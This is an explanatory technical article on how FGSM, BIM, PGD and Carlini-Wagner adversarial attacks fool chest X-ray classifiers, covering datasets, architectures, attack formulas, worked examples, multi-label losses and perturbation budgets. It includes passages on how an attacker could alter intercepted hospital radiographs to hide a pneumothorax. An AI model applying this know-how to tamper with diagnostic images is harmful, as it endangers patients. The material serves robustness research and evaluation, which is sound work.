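# How FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner Attacks Affect Chest X-Ray Classifiers of Different Architectures

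## What does it mean to attack a chest X-ray classifier?

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes in a chest X-ray and outputs a score for each disease it is trained to detect. Chest radiography is the most common imaging examination in the world. In *CheXpert* (2019), Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues expect automated reading to help with tasks such as ordering a radiologist's worklist by urgency or screening large populations.

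An adversarial attack computes a small change to the pixels of a radiograph that makes the classifier's output wrong, but a radiologist would still see the same disease in the image. Four methods recur in the research. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes the change in one step, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) take many smaller steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that still causes an error.

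*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) includes a radiograph printed with its report. After a biopsy, air had leaked into the space between the patient's left lung and the chest wall, a condition called pneumothorax. A large pneumothorax can kill, but its only sign on the film may be a thin line where the lung now ends, with a dark, empty strip outside it. The report also mentions a mass in the right chest, so the image has two labels, mass and pneumothorax.

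### From pixels to a diagnosis

Chest radiographs typically measure about 3000 by 2000 pixels. Wang and colleagues released theirs at 1024 by 1024, and most classifiers use even smaller images. Irvin and colleagues used 320 by 320 pixels. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, used 224 by 224, the most common size. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* describes a typical routine for a set of children's radiographs, in which the centre of each image is cropped to a square and then shrunk to 224 by 224. This leaves 50,176 pixels, less than one percent of a full-size radiograph, which is little detail for detecting a disease whose sign may be one thin line.

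Each pixel is a shade of grey. Hospital files record more shades than the eye can distinguish, and researchers usually convert them to whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), as in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). Many networks start from weights learned on colour photographs and need three colour channels, so the software copies the grey image into all three.

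At the other end the network produces a raw score for each disease, the logit $z$. In a classifier that scores each disease separately, the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 1.5 for pneumothorax gives a probability of 0.82, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The software then compares the probability with a threshold and reports the disease as present or absent. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.5 for a classifier of a single disease. For a classifier with 15 labels, it uses a separate threshold for each label, chosen to best balance missed cases against false alarms on a validation set. Rare diseases often get low probabilities even when they are present, so one threshold for all labels would work poorly for some of them.

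The classification task can take three forms. A binary task has one yes-or-no question, such as whether the X-ray shows pneumonia. Researchers sometimes create a binary task from data with more detailed labels. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) merged 14 disease labels into one "disease" class, with "non-disease" as the other. A single-choice task has several classes, such as normal, tuberculosis and COVID-19, and exactly one is correct. The probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the total of the others. In a multi-label task, each disease has its own probability, and several can be high at once.

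Only a multi-label classifier can record both the mass and the pneumothorax on the biopsy patient's radiograph. A single-choice classifier would have to drop one of them. A binary task merges them into "disease", so the image would get the same label even if the classifier detected the mass but missed the pneumothorax. Binary tasks have nevertheless been the most common in research on attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed publications from 2018 to 2021 and found that nine used a binary task.

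### The datasets

A handful of public collections supply nearly all the images:

- ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 frontal radiographs of 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health. Wang and colleagues obtained its 14 disease labels by running text-mining software over the radiologists' reports.
- CheXpert has 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. A rule-based program that Irvin and colleagues wrote marks 14 observations in each report as positive, negative or uncertain.
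- PadChest has more than 160,000 images of 67,000 patients at a hospital in Alicante, Spain. According to Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, choosing among 174 findings, and a neural network labelled the rest.
- MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 images from a hospital in Boston, and *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) puts the number of patients at 65,379. Johnson and colleagues derived 14 labels from the reports with two text-mining tools.
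- The Guangzhou pneumonia set, which Kermany (2018), in *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images*, published, has 5,856 radiographs of children aged one to five. Two doctors labelled them and a third checked the labels of the 624 test images, as *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* reports.
- COVIDx, which the developers of *COVID-Net* (2020) assembled from five open collections, began with 13,975 images from 13,870 patient cases. A later version, *COVIDx CXR-3* (2022), has 30,386 images of 17,026 patients.
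- The Shenzhen set has only 662 images, each either normal or showing tuberculosis.

In the four large collections, most labels record what software found in a report, and nobody checked them against the image. Wang and colleagues had people read 900 of the reports behind ChestX-ray14, and about one in eighteen of the software's pneumothorax labels was wrong. In the training part of MIMIC-CXR, both tools found a pneumothorax in 9,317 studies and disagreed about it in another 1,328. Radiologists also hedge, with phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax", which the CheXpert program labels as uncertain. This matters because an attack succeeds when the classifier's answer differs from the label, and some labels are already wrong before the attack.

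### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The classifiers belong to two families, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses over wider and wider areas. VGG is a plain stack of such layers. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. In DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that this keeps the training signal from fading in a deep network. Inception applies filters of several sizes side by side, MobileNet splits each convolution into operations that need less computation so that it can run on small devices, and EfficientNet scales depth, width and image size together. A vision transformer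 (ViT) cuts the image into patches. The common ViT-B/16 model turns a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and in every layer, self-attention updates each patch with a weighted mix of information from all the patches. A patch at the top of the left lung can therefore affect one at the bottom of the right lung from the first layer on, whereas this takes many layers in a convolutional network. DeiT is a ViT with a training recipe that needs less data. Swin limits self-attention to small windows and shifts them from layer to layer, which makes it somewhat more like a convolutional network.

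The usual choice for chest X-rays is DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers. *CheXNet* (2017), an early and much-cited pneumonia detector, is a network of this kind. Irvin and colleagues compared DenseNet-121 with three other convolutional networks and got their best results with it. It is less standard in studies of attacks. Nine of the 16 publications in Ghamizi and colleagues' review tested a single architecture, which was a ResNet in four of them and DenseNet-121 in only two.

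### Altering the radiograph

The attacked image is $x+\delta$, where $x$ is the original radiograph and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the change to each pixel. It is an adversarial example if the change is slight, the pneumothorax is still visible, and the classifier's answer has gone from right to wrong. The definition in *Adversarial Heart Attack* (2021) also requires that the image's true class stay the same while the network's prediction changes. Suppose the classifier's probability threshold for pneumothorax is 0.4. The clean image has a logit of 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82, so the classifier reports the disease. If the perturbation lowers the logit to −2, the probability falls to 0.12 and the classifier no longer reports it.

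To find such a perturbation, an attack uses the same kind of calculation as training. Training computes how a small change in each weight of the network would affect the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the label. These effects form the gradient, which is used to adjust the weights and make the loss smaller. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes how a small change in each *pixel* would affect the loss, and adjusts the pixels to make the loss larger. Even if each of the 50,176 pixels changes by only one shade of grey, in the direction that increases the loss, the small effects can add up to a large change in the logit.

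"Slight" needs a number, and two are in common use. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any one pixel, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Two perturbations with the same L2 norm can have very different L∞ norms. Suppose one perturbation shifts every pixel of a 224 by 224 radiograph by one shade, and another shifts a single pixel by 224 shades. Both have an L2 norm of 224, but their L∞ norms are 1 and 224. The first is practically invisible, while the second leaves an obvious dot. An attack normally works under a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps one of the norms. FGSM, BIM and PGD usually have an L∞ budget, so they can change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The Carlini-Wagner attack in its best-known form has no fixed budget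 and tries to minimize the L2 norm.

Computing the gradient requires the network itself. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target classifier's weights and computes the perturbation directly on the target. Someone who can intercept images on a hospital's computer network but has no copy of its classifier can instead try a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on another classifier, the surrogate, and hoping that it also causes errors in the target. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues call this a black-box attack, as many papers do. Ghamizi and colleagues reserve that term for attacks by someone who knows nothing about the target, and call an attack gray-box if the attacker has the target's dataset.

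Attacks also differ in the error they aim for. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker chose in advance, such as "no pneumothorax, but an enlarged heart". The error can be a missed finding or a false one. In one example from Pal and colleagues, PGD caused a radiograph labeled "No Finding" to be classified as showing pneumothorax and emphysema, which in a clinic would be a false alarm about an emergency.

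When an image has several labels, it is less obvious whether an untargeted attack has succeeded. Pal and colleagues count a success only if the score for every disease the image really shows falls below its threshold. By that rule, an attack on the biopsy patient's radiograph that hides the pneumothorax but leaves the mass has failed. By a looser rule that counts any wrong label, it has succeeded. Opinions differ on whether multi-label classifiers are easy to attack, perhaps because each view can be right under a different rule. Ghamizi and colleagues consider them much easier targets than single-label classifiers because the boundaries between their classes are more blended. Curl and colleagues point out that a perturbation has to overcome several thresholds at once.

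### Before and after

The damage from an attack has to be measured against clean performance, which is how well the classifier does on unaltered images. For chest X-rays, clean performance is often modest. One of the networks that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 0.70 on 200 test images, so it got about 60 of them wrong before any attack. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under attack. If an attack on that network left 40 of the 200 images right, robust accuracy would be 20%. Papers calculate the attack success rate in two ways. In this example it would be 80% if it covers every error, and 71% if it covers only the 140 images that the network got right before the attack.

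Unlike accuracy, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a clean AUC of 0.80 for pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, so the image with the pneumothorax scored higher in about four out of five such pairs. An attack can push the AUC well below 0.5. If it lowers the score of the biopsy patient's radiograph from 0.82 to 0.12 and raises a healthy person's from 0.10 to 0.70, that pair is now in the wrong order. When every pair is in the wrong order, the AUC is 0.

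## How do FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack work?

FGSM, BIM and PGD search for the most damaging perturbation within a size limit, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. All four rely on the combined effect of many tiny pixel changes.

### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest possible classifier multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products to get the logit. A perturbation $\delta$ then shifts the logit by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest drop comes from moving every pixel by the full ε, darker where its weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. With $n$ pixels and a mean absolute weight $\bar w$, the drop is

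$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, n\, \bar w$$

The usual 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and each pixel changes by one shade of grey in the direction that lowers the logit, the logit drops by 50,176 × 0.01 / 255, or about 1.97. One shade is 1/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The pneumothorax logit of 1.5 in the earlier example would fall to −0.47 and the probability from 0.82 to 0.39, just under the threshold of 0.4. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01, changing each pixel by one shade in a random direction typically shifts the logit by 0.009, which is 224 times less.

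Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. They added that designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train.

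This argument assumes that the mean weight stays fixed as the number of pixels $n$ grows, which makes the damage proportional to $n$. In practice, networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2018) took this into account and found that vulnerability grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so going from 224 by 224 to 448 by 448 pixels would double the vulnerability, not quadruple it. The paper proved this for untrained networks of almost any architecture, and in its experiments the pattern persisted after training. This is some reason to expect only modest differences between convolutional networks with the same input size, but the proof doesn't cover trained weights or the self-attention of vision transformers.

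Researchers disagree about how linear real networks are. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at kinks, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different pieces. It also found more kinks in the FGSM direction than in random ones, and argues that this refutes the linear explanation. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the target class's logit along straight lines from 1,000 images to their adversarial versions and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since the logit can change almost linearly across many kinks if its slope changes little at each one. The linear picture is probably good enough to explain why small changes work, but too unreliable to find the best change in one step.

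### FGSM: one step

A real network has no single weight per pixel, but near a given image the gradient plays the same role. Let $J(x,y)$ be the loss for image $x$ with label $y$. For a small perturbation,

$$J(x+\delta,y) \approx J(x,y) + \sum_i \delta_i\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}$$

Each pixel has its own term in the sum, so the attack can maximize them one by one. The best choice is to move each pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, which gives the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method:

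$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. It discards the size of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it a lot. Under an L2 budget, the best step instead keeps the proportions of the gradient and moves the more influential pixels further.

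The result can contain pixels darker than black or brighter than white, so a further step has to clip them to the valid range. In CleverHans, an early software library of attacks, this clipping is an option the user sets, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

For a linear classifier, no perturbation within the same per-pixel limit does more damage than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a change that would be large for a radiograph but leaves the digits readable.

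A targeted version uses the loss for the class $t$ that the attacker wants and subtracts the step, so that this loss falls:

$$x_{adv} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,t)\big)$$

The same change of sign turns BIM and PGD into targeted attacks.

### Where one step goes wrong

A classifier with only two pixels is enough to show how FGSM can fail. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two pixels, and suppose that the classifier detects the disease as long as the margin

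$$m = 1 - 0.5a - 0.1b + ab$$

is above 0. Each pixel may change by at most 1, in units that do not matter here, and both pixels are far enough from black and white that the valid range plays no part. On the clean image $a$ and $b$ are 0 and $m$ is 1. The loss rises as $m$ falls, so the attack moves each pixel against the gradient of the margin, which is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} = b - 0.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial b} = a - 0.1$$

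At the clean image, both partial derivatives of the margin are negative, −0.5 and −0.1, so FGSM increases both pixels by 1 and lands on (1, 1). The linear estimate of the margin there is 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The actual margin is 1.4, because the term $ab$, whose gradient is zero at the clean image, adds 1. The attack has therefore raised the margin from 1 to 1.4 and made the classifier more confident in the right answer.

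FGSM fails here at every ε because the margin $m$ never drops below 0.91 along the diagonal where both pixels change equally. But $m$ is −0.4 at (1, −1), so a user who saw only the FGSM result might wrongly call the classifier robust.

### BIM: many small steps

The basic iterative method recomputes the gradient after every small step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced it with the update rule

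$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big)\Big\}$$

where α is the step size. The clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its *original* value and within the valid range. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the rule for a proposed value $x'_i$ is

$$\min\big\{255,\; x_i+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\varepsilon,\; x'_i\}\big\}$$

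With a budget of 8 shades, a pixel with an original value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0.

With a step of 0.25, BIM takes the following path on the two-pixel classifier:

| Step | Gradient of $m$ before the step | New position $(a, b)$ | New margin $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5, −0.1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.9125 |
| 2 | (−0.25, 0.15) | (0.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.4) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.4625 |
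| 4 | (−0.75, 0.65) | (1, −0.5) | 0.05 |
| 5 | (−1, 0.9) | (1, −0.75) | −0.175 |

The first step moves in the same direction as FGSM. Then the gradient for $b$ changes sign, so $b$ moves the other way, and the attack succeeds at the fifth step. Without clipping, $a$ would have reached 1.25 at that step. A sixth step would reach the corner (1, −1).

The number of steps decides whether the attack succeeds here. Four steps of 0.25 reach the limit only if a pixel never changes direction, but $b$ moved the wrong way on its first step and used its second to return. Kurakin and colleagues allowed for some wasted steps by running $\min(\varepsilon+4,\ 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps of one shade each, which is 5 steps for a budget of 4 shades and 10 for a budget of 8. If one unit in the two-pixel example stands for 4 shades, their rule gives the five steps that BIM needs. Another common convention sets the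 step size by dividing the budget by the number of steps, α = ε/T. With T = 4, BIM would stop at (1, −0.5), where $m$ is still 0.05, and the attack would fail.

Several chest X-ray studies also use a momentum variant, called MIM or MI-FGSM, which Dong, Liao and colleagues introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). It takes the sign of a decaying sum of all gradients so far, rather than the latest gradient alone. This makes the direction steadier and the attack less likely to get stuck.

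### PGD: the same steps from a random start

Projected gradient descent is older than adversarial examples. It is a general method for optimizing a function inside a permitted region: take a step and, if it leads outside, return to the nearest permitted point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the problem

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(x+\delta,\, y)$$

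and used the update

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

where Π is the projection, the return to the nearest permitted point. (Their formula as printed has the gradient at $x$, but the method needs it at the current point $x_t$.) For an L∞ budget, the nearest permitted point is the one that per-pixel clipping gives, so this step is identical to BIM's. Under an L2 budget the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor until its length is ε.

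The main difference from BIM is the starting point. PGD first adds random noise to every pixel, uniformly between −ε and ε:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

PGD can also restart several times from fresh noise and keep the most damaging result. On the two-pixel classifier, the outcome depends heavily on the starting point. From (0.3, −0.2), with steps of 0.25, PGD reaches (1, −0.95) at the third step, with a margin of −0.355, two steps sooner than BIM. From (−0.4, 0.6), it moves the opposite way and ends in the corner (−1, 1), where the margin is 0.4 and any small step within the limit would raise it. The attack is stuck in a local optimum and fails, although BIM succeeded from its fixed start. With very small steps, 32% of all starting points lead to the wrong corner, so three independent starts give a 97% chance of at least one success.

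This seems to be less of a problem with real images. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images from two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find perturbations that raise the loss much more than PGD's do, which is why PGD became the usual test of robustness. They did not test radiographs, and restarts still made some difference in their results. On a digit classifier hardened by adversarial training, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one start and 90.4% after 40 steps from each of 20 starts.

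Papers on medical images do not use the names BIM and PGD consistently. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rao, Cao and colleagues, 2020) defines PGD for chest X-rays by its uniform random start. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023), which attacked classifiers of CT, mammography and MRI images, gives nearly the same formula for both attacks and mentions no random start for either. A reported difference between BIM and PGD may therefore come from the random start, different step settings or the software.

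### Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to break defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They found that distillation made their network's logits roughly 100 times larger. This pushed the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to exactly zero, so attacks that relied on that gradient could not change the image. Their attack computes its loss from the logits instead, and it succeeded on every image.

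Its starting point is the problem of finding the shortest perturbation that changes the classification, which is hard to solve directly because a classification flips abruptly. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a smoother penalty and added it to the squared length:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The penalty $f$ is a margin between logits. *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents another software library, gives the untargeted form for an image with the correct class $y$:

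$$f(x') = \max\Big(z_y(x') - \max_{i\neq y} z_i(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The difference inside the penalty is positive while the correct class has the highest logit and negative once another class overtakes it. The original attack is targeted, so it instead subtracts the target class's logit from the highest logit among the other classes. Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties. The best needed about a third as much distortion as the worst, which was cross-entropy, the loss that FGSM, BIM and PGD normally use.

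The parameter κ is called the confidence. At κ = 0 the penalty stops falling as soon as the classification changes, so the result lies right at the boundary. With a larger κ, the penalty keeps falling past the boundary until the wrong class leads by κ.

The constant $c$ sets how much an error is worth compared with a short perturbation. The two-pixel classifier shows why it needs a search. With $m$ as the margin and κ = 0, the attack minimizes $a^2 + b^2 + c\cdot\max(m, 0)$:

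- At $c$ = 1, the minimum is at (0.3, −0.1), where $m$ is 0.83. Going further would cost more in length than it gains, so the attack fails.
- At $c$ = 1.5, the minimum moves to (0.73, −0.47), where $m$ is 0.34, and the attack fails again.
- From about $c$ = 1.6 upwards, the minimum lies on the boundary, near (0.92, −0.66), at a length of 1.13. BIM's successful perturbation has a length of 1.25.

In theory, any larger $c$ gives the same answer here. In practice, a large $c$ makes the first steps greedy, so they cross the boundary at whatever point is easiest to reach. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works, raising $c$ after a failure, lowering it after a success, and keeping the shortest successful perturbation. With κ = 0.2, the two-pixel attack would continue to about (1.02, −0.75), where $m$ is −0.2 and the length is 1.27. This point is outside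 the limit of 1 per pixel, which this attack does not impose.

Even without κ, the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm is not the one with the smallest maximum change per pixel. Under a limit of 0.85 per pixel, PGD could still succeed at the corner (0.85, −0.85), but the Carlini-Wagner solution would break the limit because it changes one pixel by 0.92.

Keeping the pixels between black and white takes one more device. The attack does not optimize the pixels themselves but a new variable $w_i$ for each, with

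$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, whatever value $w_i$ takes. The full objective is then

$$\min_w\; \Big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\Big\|_2^2 + c\cdot f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\Big)$$

and Adam, a standard optimizer for training networks, minimizes it. The device has a side effect on radiographs, whose borders are often pure black. A black pixel corresponds to a $w_i$ of minus infinity, and the code in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) multiplies by a constant to avoid this. Even so, the curve is nearly flat there, so a step in $w_i$ barely changes the pixel. The attack does most of its work in the greys.

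The Carlini-Wagner attack's perturbations can be so small that rounding pixel values to store the image erases them. For 299-by-299-pixel colour photographs, Carlini and Wagner report a mean L2 distance of 0.32 for untargeted attacks. Spread evenly, that would change each colour value by about 0.16 of a shade, which would disappear when rounded to whole shades. They count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding, and when rounding spoils an example, they repair it by changing one pixel at a time.

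A result labelled "CW" may not come from the original Carlini-Wagner attack. Mądry and colleagues use the label for PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin as its loss. That version limits how much each pixel can change, but does not try to minimise the perturbation's overall size.

### What each attack costs

An attack's computation is naturally measured in gradient evaluations, each a forward and a backward pass through the network. FGSM needs one. BIM and PGD need one per step, and PGD repeats its steps for every restart. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 iterations each. This was more than they usually needed, since Adam came within 5% of the best result in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes nine values of $c$ with 50 iterations each as a common setting, which takes far less computation.

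| Attack and setting | Gradient evaluations per image |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 |
| BIM, original rule at a budget of 8 shades | 10 |
| PGD, 20 steps from one start | 20 |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 50 | 450 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 × 10,000 | 200,000 |

The two Carlini-Wagner settings differ by a factor of more than 400, so the attack's name alone does not show how much computation a study used. The setting that uses less computation also starts at $c$ = 0.001. If the software only doubles $c$ after each failure, nine values reach only 0.256, and on handwritten digits Carlini and Wagner rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1.

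### Attacking several labels at once

The update rules of FGSM, BIM and PGD carry over unchanged to a classifier with a separate score for each disease. Only the loss changes. Rao and colleagues put each logit through a sigmoid and use binary cross-entropy, which adds up over the labels $k$, with $y_k$ = 1 for a disease that is present and 0 for one that is absent:

$$J = -\sum_k \Big[y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\Big]$$

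Its gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

The loss gradient weights each label by its current error, which makes the loss a poor objective for an attack. Suppose the classifier gives the biopsy patient's radiograph a probability of 0.82 for pneumothorax and only 0.30 for the mass, so it already misses the mass. The weights are 0.18 and 0.70 in size, so the first step gives almost four times as much weight to the label that is wrong. As the attack proceeds, any label that flips gains even more weight. The loss can therefore be high because a few labels are very wrong while the others remain correct.

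The attacker also has to decide which labels to change. Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, divide them into labels to flip, labels to keep, and labels that are free to change or stay the same. To hide the pneumothorax without drawing attention, an attacker would flip its label and keep the label for the mass. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) points out that an attack that doesn't specify labels to keep may change many others as a side effect, while keeping them fixed leaves fewer perturbations to choose from. Other attacks in the literature aim to hide every label, reverse every label, or make as many labels as possible appear. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, tried to make as many labels as possible appear on photographs. Iterative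 attacks did much better than one-step attacks and could sometimes make every label in the dataset appear.

An attack's loss does not always match its goal. Pal and colleagues want the classifier to miss every disease that is present, but their loss is the negative binary cross-entropy against the original labels, which also rewards false alarms for absent diseases. The classifiers of Ghamizi and colleagues all have 18 logits, even where the training data lacked some of the diseases. Training left the missing labels out of the loss, and an attack should do the same, or part of its gradient will go toward changing meaningless scores.

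The Carlini-Wagner margin needs a larger change because it assumes that the highest logit marks the predicted class, as *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) notes. A classifier that scores each finding separately has no single predicted class. If the biopsy patient's radiograph has a logit of 1.5 for pneumothorax and 2.0 for the mass, the classifier has detected both. But the original margin for pneumothorax is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, so at κ = 0 the attack would count as successful before changing any pixels.

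The remedy is to compare each logit with its own threshold instead of with the other logits. Song and colleagues do this in their multi-label version, ML-CW. For labels with logit thresholds $\tau_k$, its penalty can be written as

$$f(x') = \sum_k \max\Big(0,\; s_k\big(z_k(x') - \tau_k\big)\Big)$$

where $s_k$ is +1 if the attacker wants the label to be absent and −1 if the attacker wants it present. Labels that the attacker does not care about stay out of the sum. A probability threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a logit of −0.41, so the pneumothorax contributes to the penalty until its logit falls that far. After that its term is 0 and the attack can concentrate on the remaining labels, which binary cross-entropy does not allow. A classifier with a single yes-or-no output needs the same form with one term, and the margin $m$ of the two-pixel example is exactly that.

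Song and colleagues also had to redefine the best result, because an attack may flip some of the chosen labels and not others. They keep the perturbation that meets the most conditions and use length only to break ties. A short perturbation from ML-CW may therefore have met only some of the conditions, so its length means little unless the study also reports how many labels it changed.

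## When are two attacks compared at equal strength?

Two attacks are compared fairly if both are allowed to change the image by the same amount and both come close to finding the worst perturbation within that limit. Chest X-ray papers often leave it unclear whether the first condition is met, because they give a budget such as ε = 0.02 without the scale of the pixel values.

### Budgets in shades of grey

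If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one shade of grey is 1/255, so a budget (ε) of 0.02 lets each pixel change by up to 5.1 shades. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) used this budget for 20 steps of PGD against several medical classifiers, including one for pneumothorax, and described the attacks as imperceptible to humans. However, *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (2024) found that perturbations of this size were faintly visible on radiology images, though nearly undetectable on ophthalmology and pathology images. At the same ε, FGSM also lowered a structural similarity score more than PGD did, probably because FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, while PGD leaves some pixels short of the limit.

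Rao and colleagues set ε to 0.3. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is 76.5 shades, almost a third of the way from black to white, and nobody would call it slight. But networks that start from weights learned on colour photographs usually expect normalized inputs, for which the software subtracts a mean from each pixel and divides by a standard deviation. *Transform normalization*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, contains the usual standard deviations for the three colour channels: 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. If the attack runs on normalized pixels, ε counts standard deviations σ, and

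$$\text{change in shades} = 255\,\sigma\,\varepsilon$$

With σ = 0.225, a budget of 0.02 shrinks to about 1.1 shades and a budget of 0.3 to about 17. The same published number can therefore mean very different attacks:

| Published ε | Shades if pixels run from 0 to 1 | From −1 to 1 | From 0 to 1, then divided by 0.225 | From −1024 to 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.0005 |
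| 0.02 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.0025 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.004 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 38 | 17 | 0.037 |

Rao and colleagues do not state their scale, so their attack may have been 15 times as large as one with ε = 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale, or only about 3 times as large. Their adversarial training budget of 4/255 doesn't settle which, because it may be in different units. One sentence stating the scale would have been enough. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), for example, state in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that they measure L∞ distance on the 0 to 1 scale, so 0.031 means 8/256.

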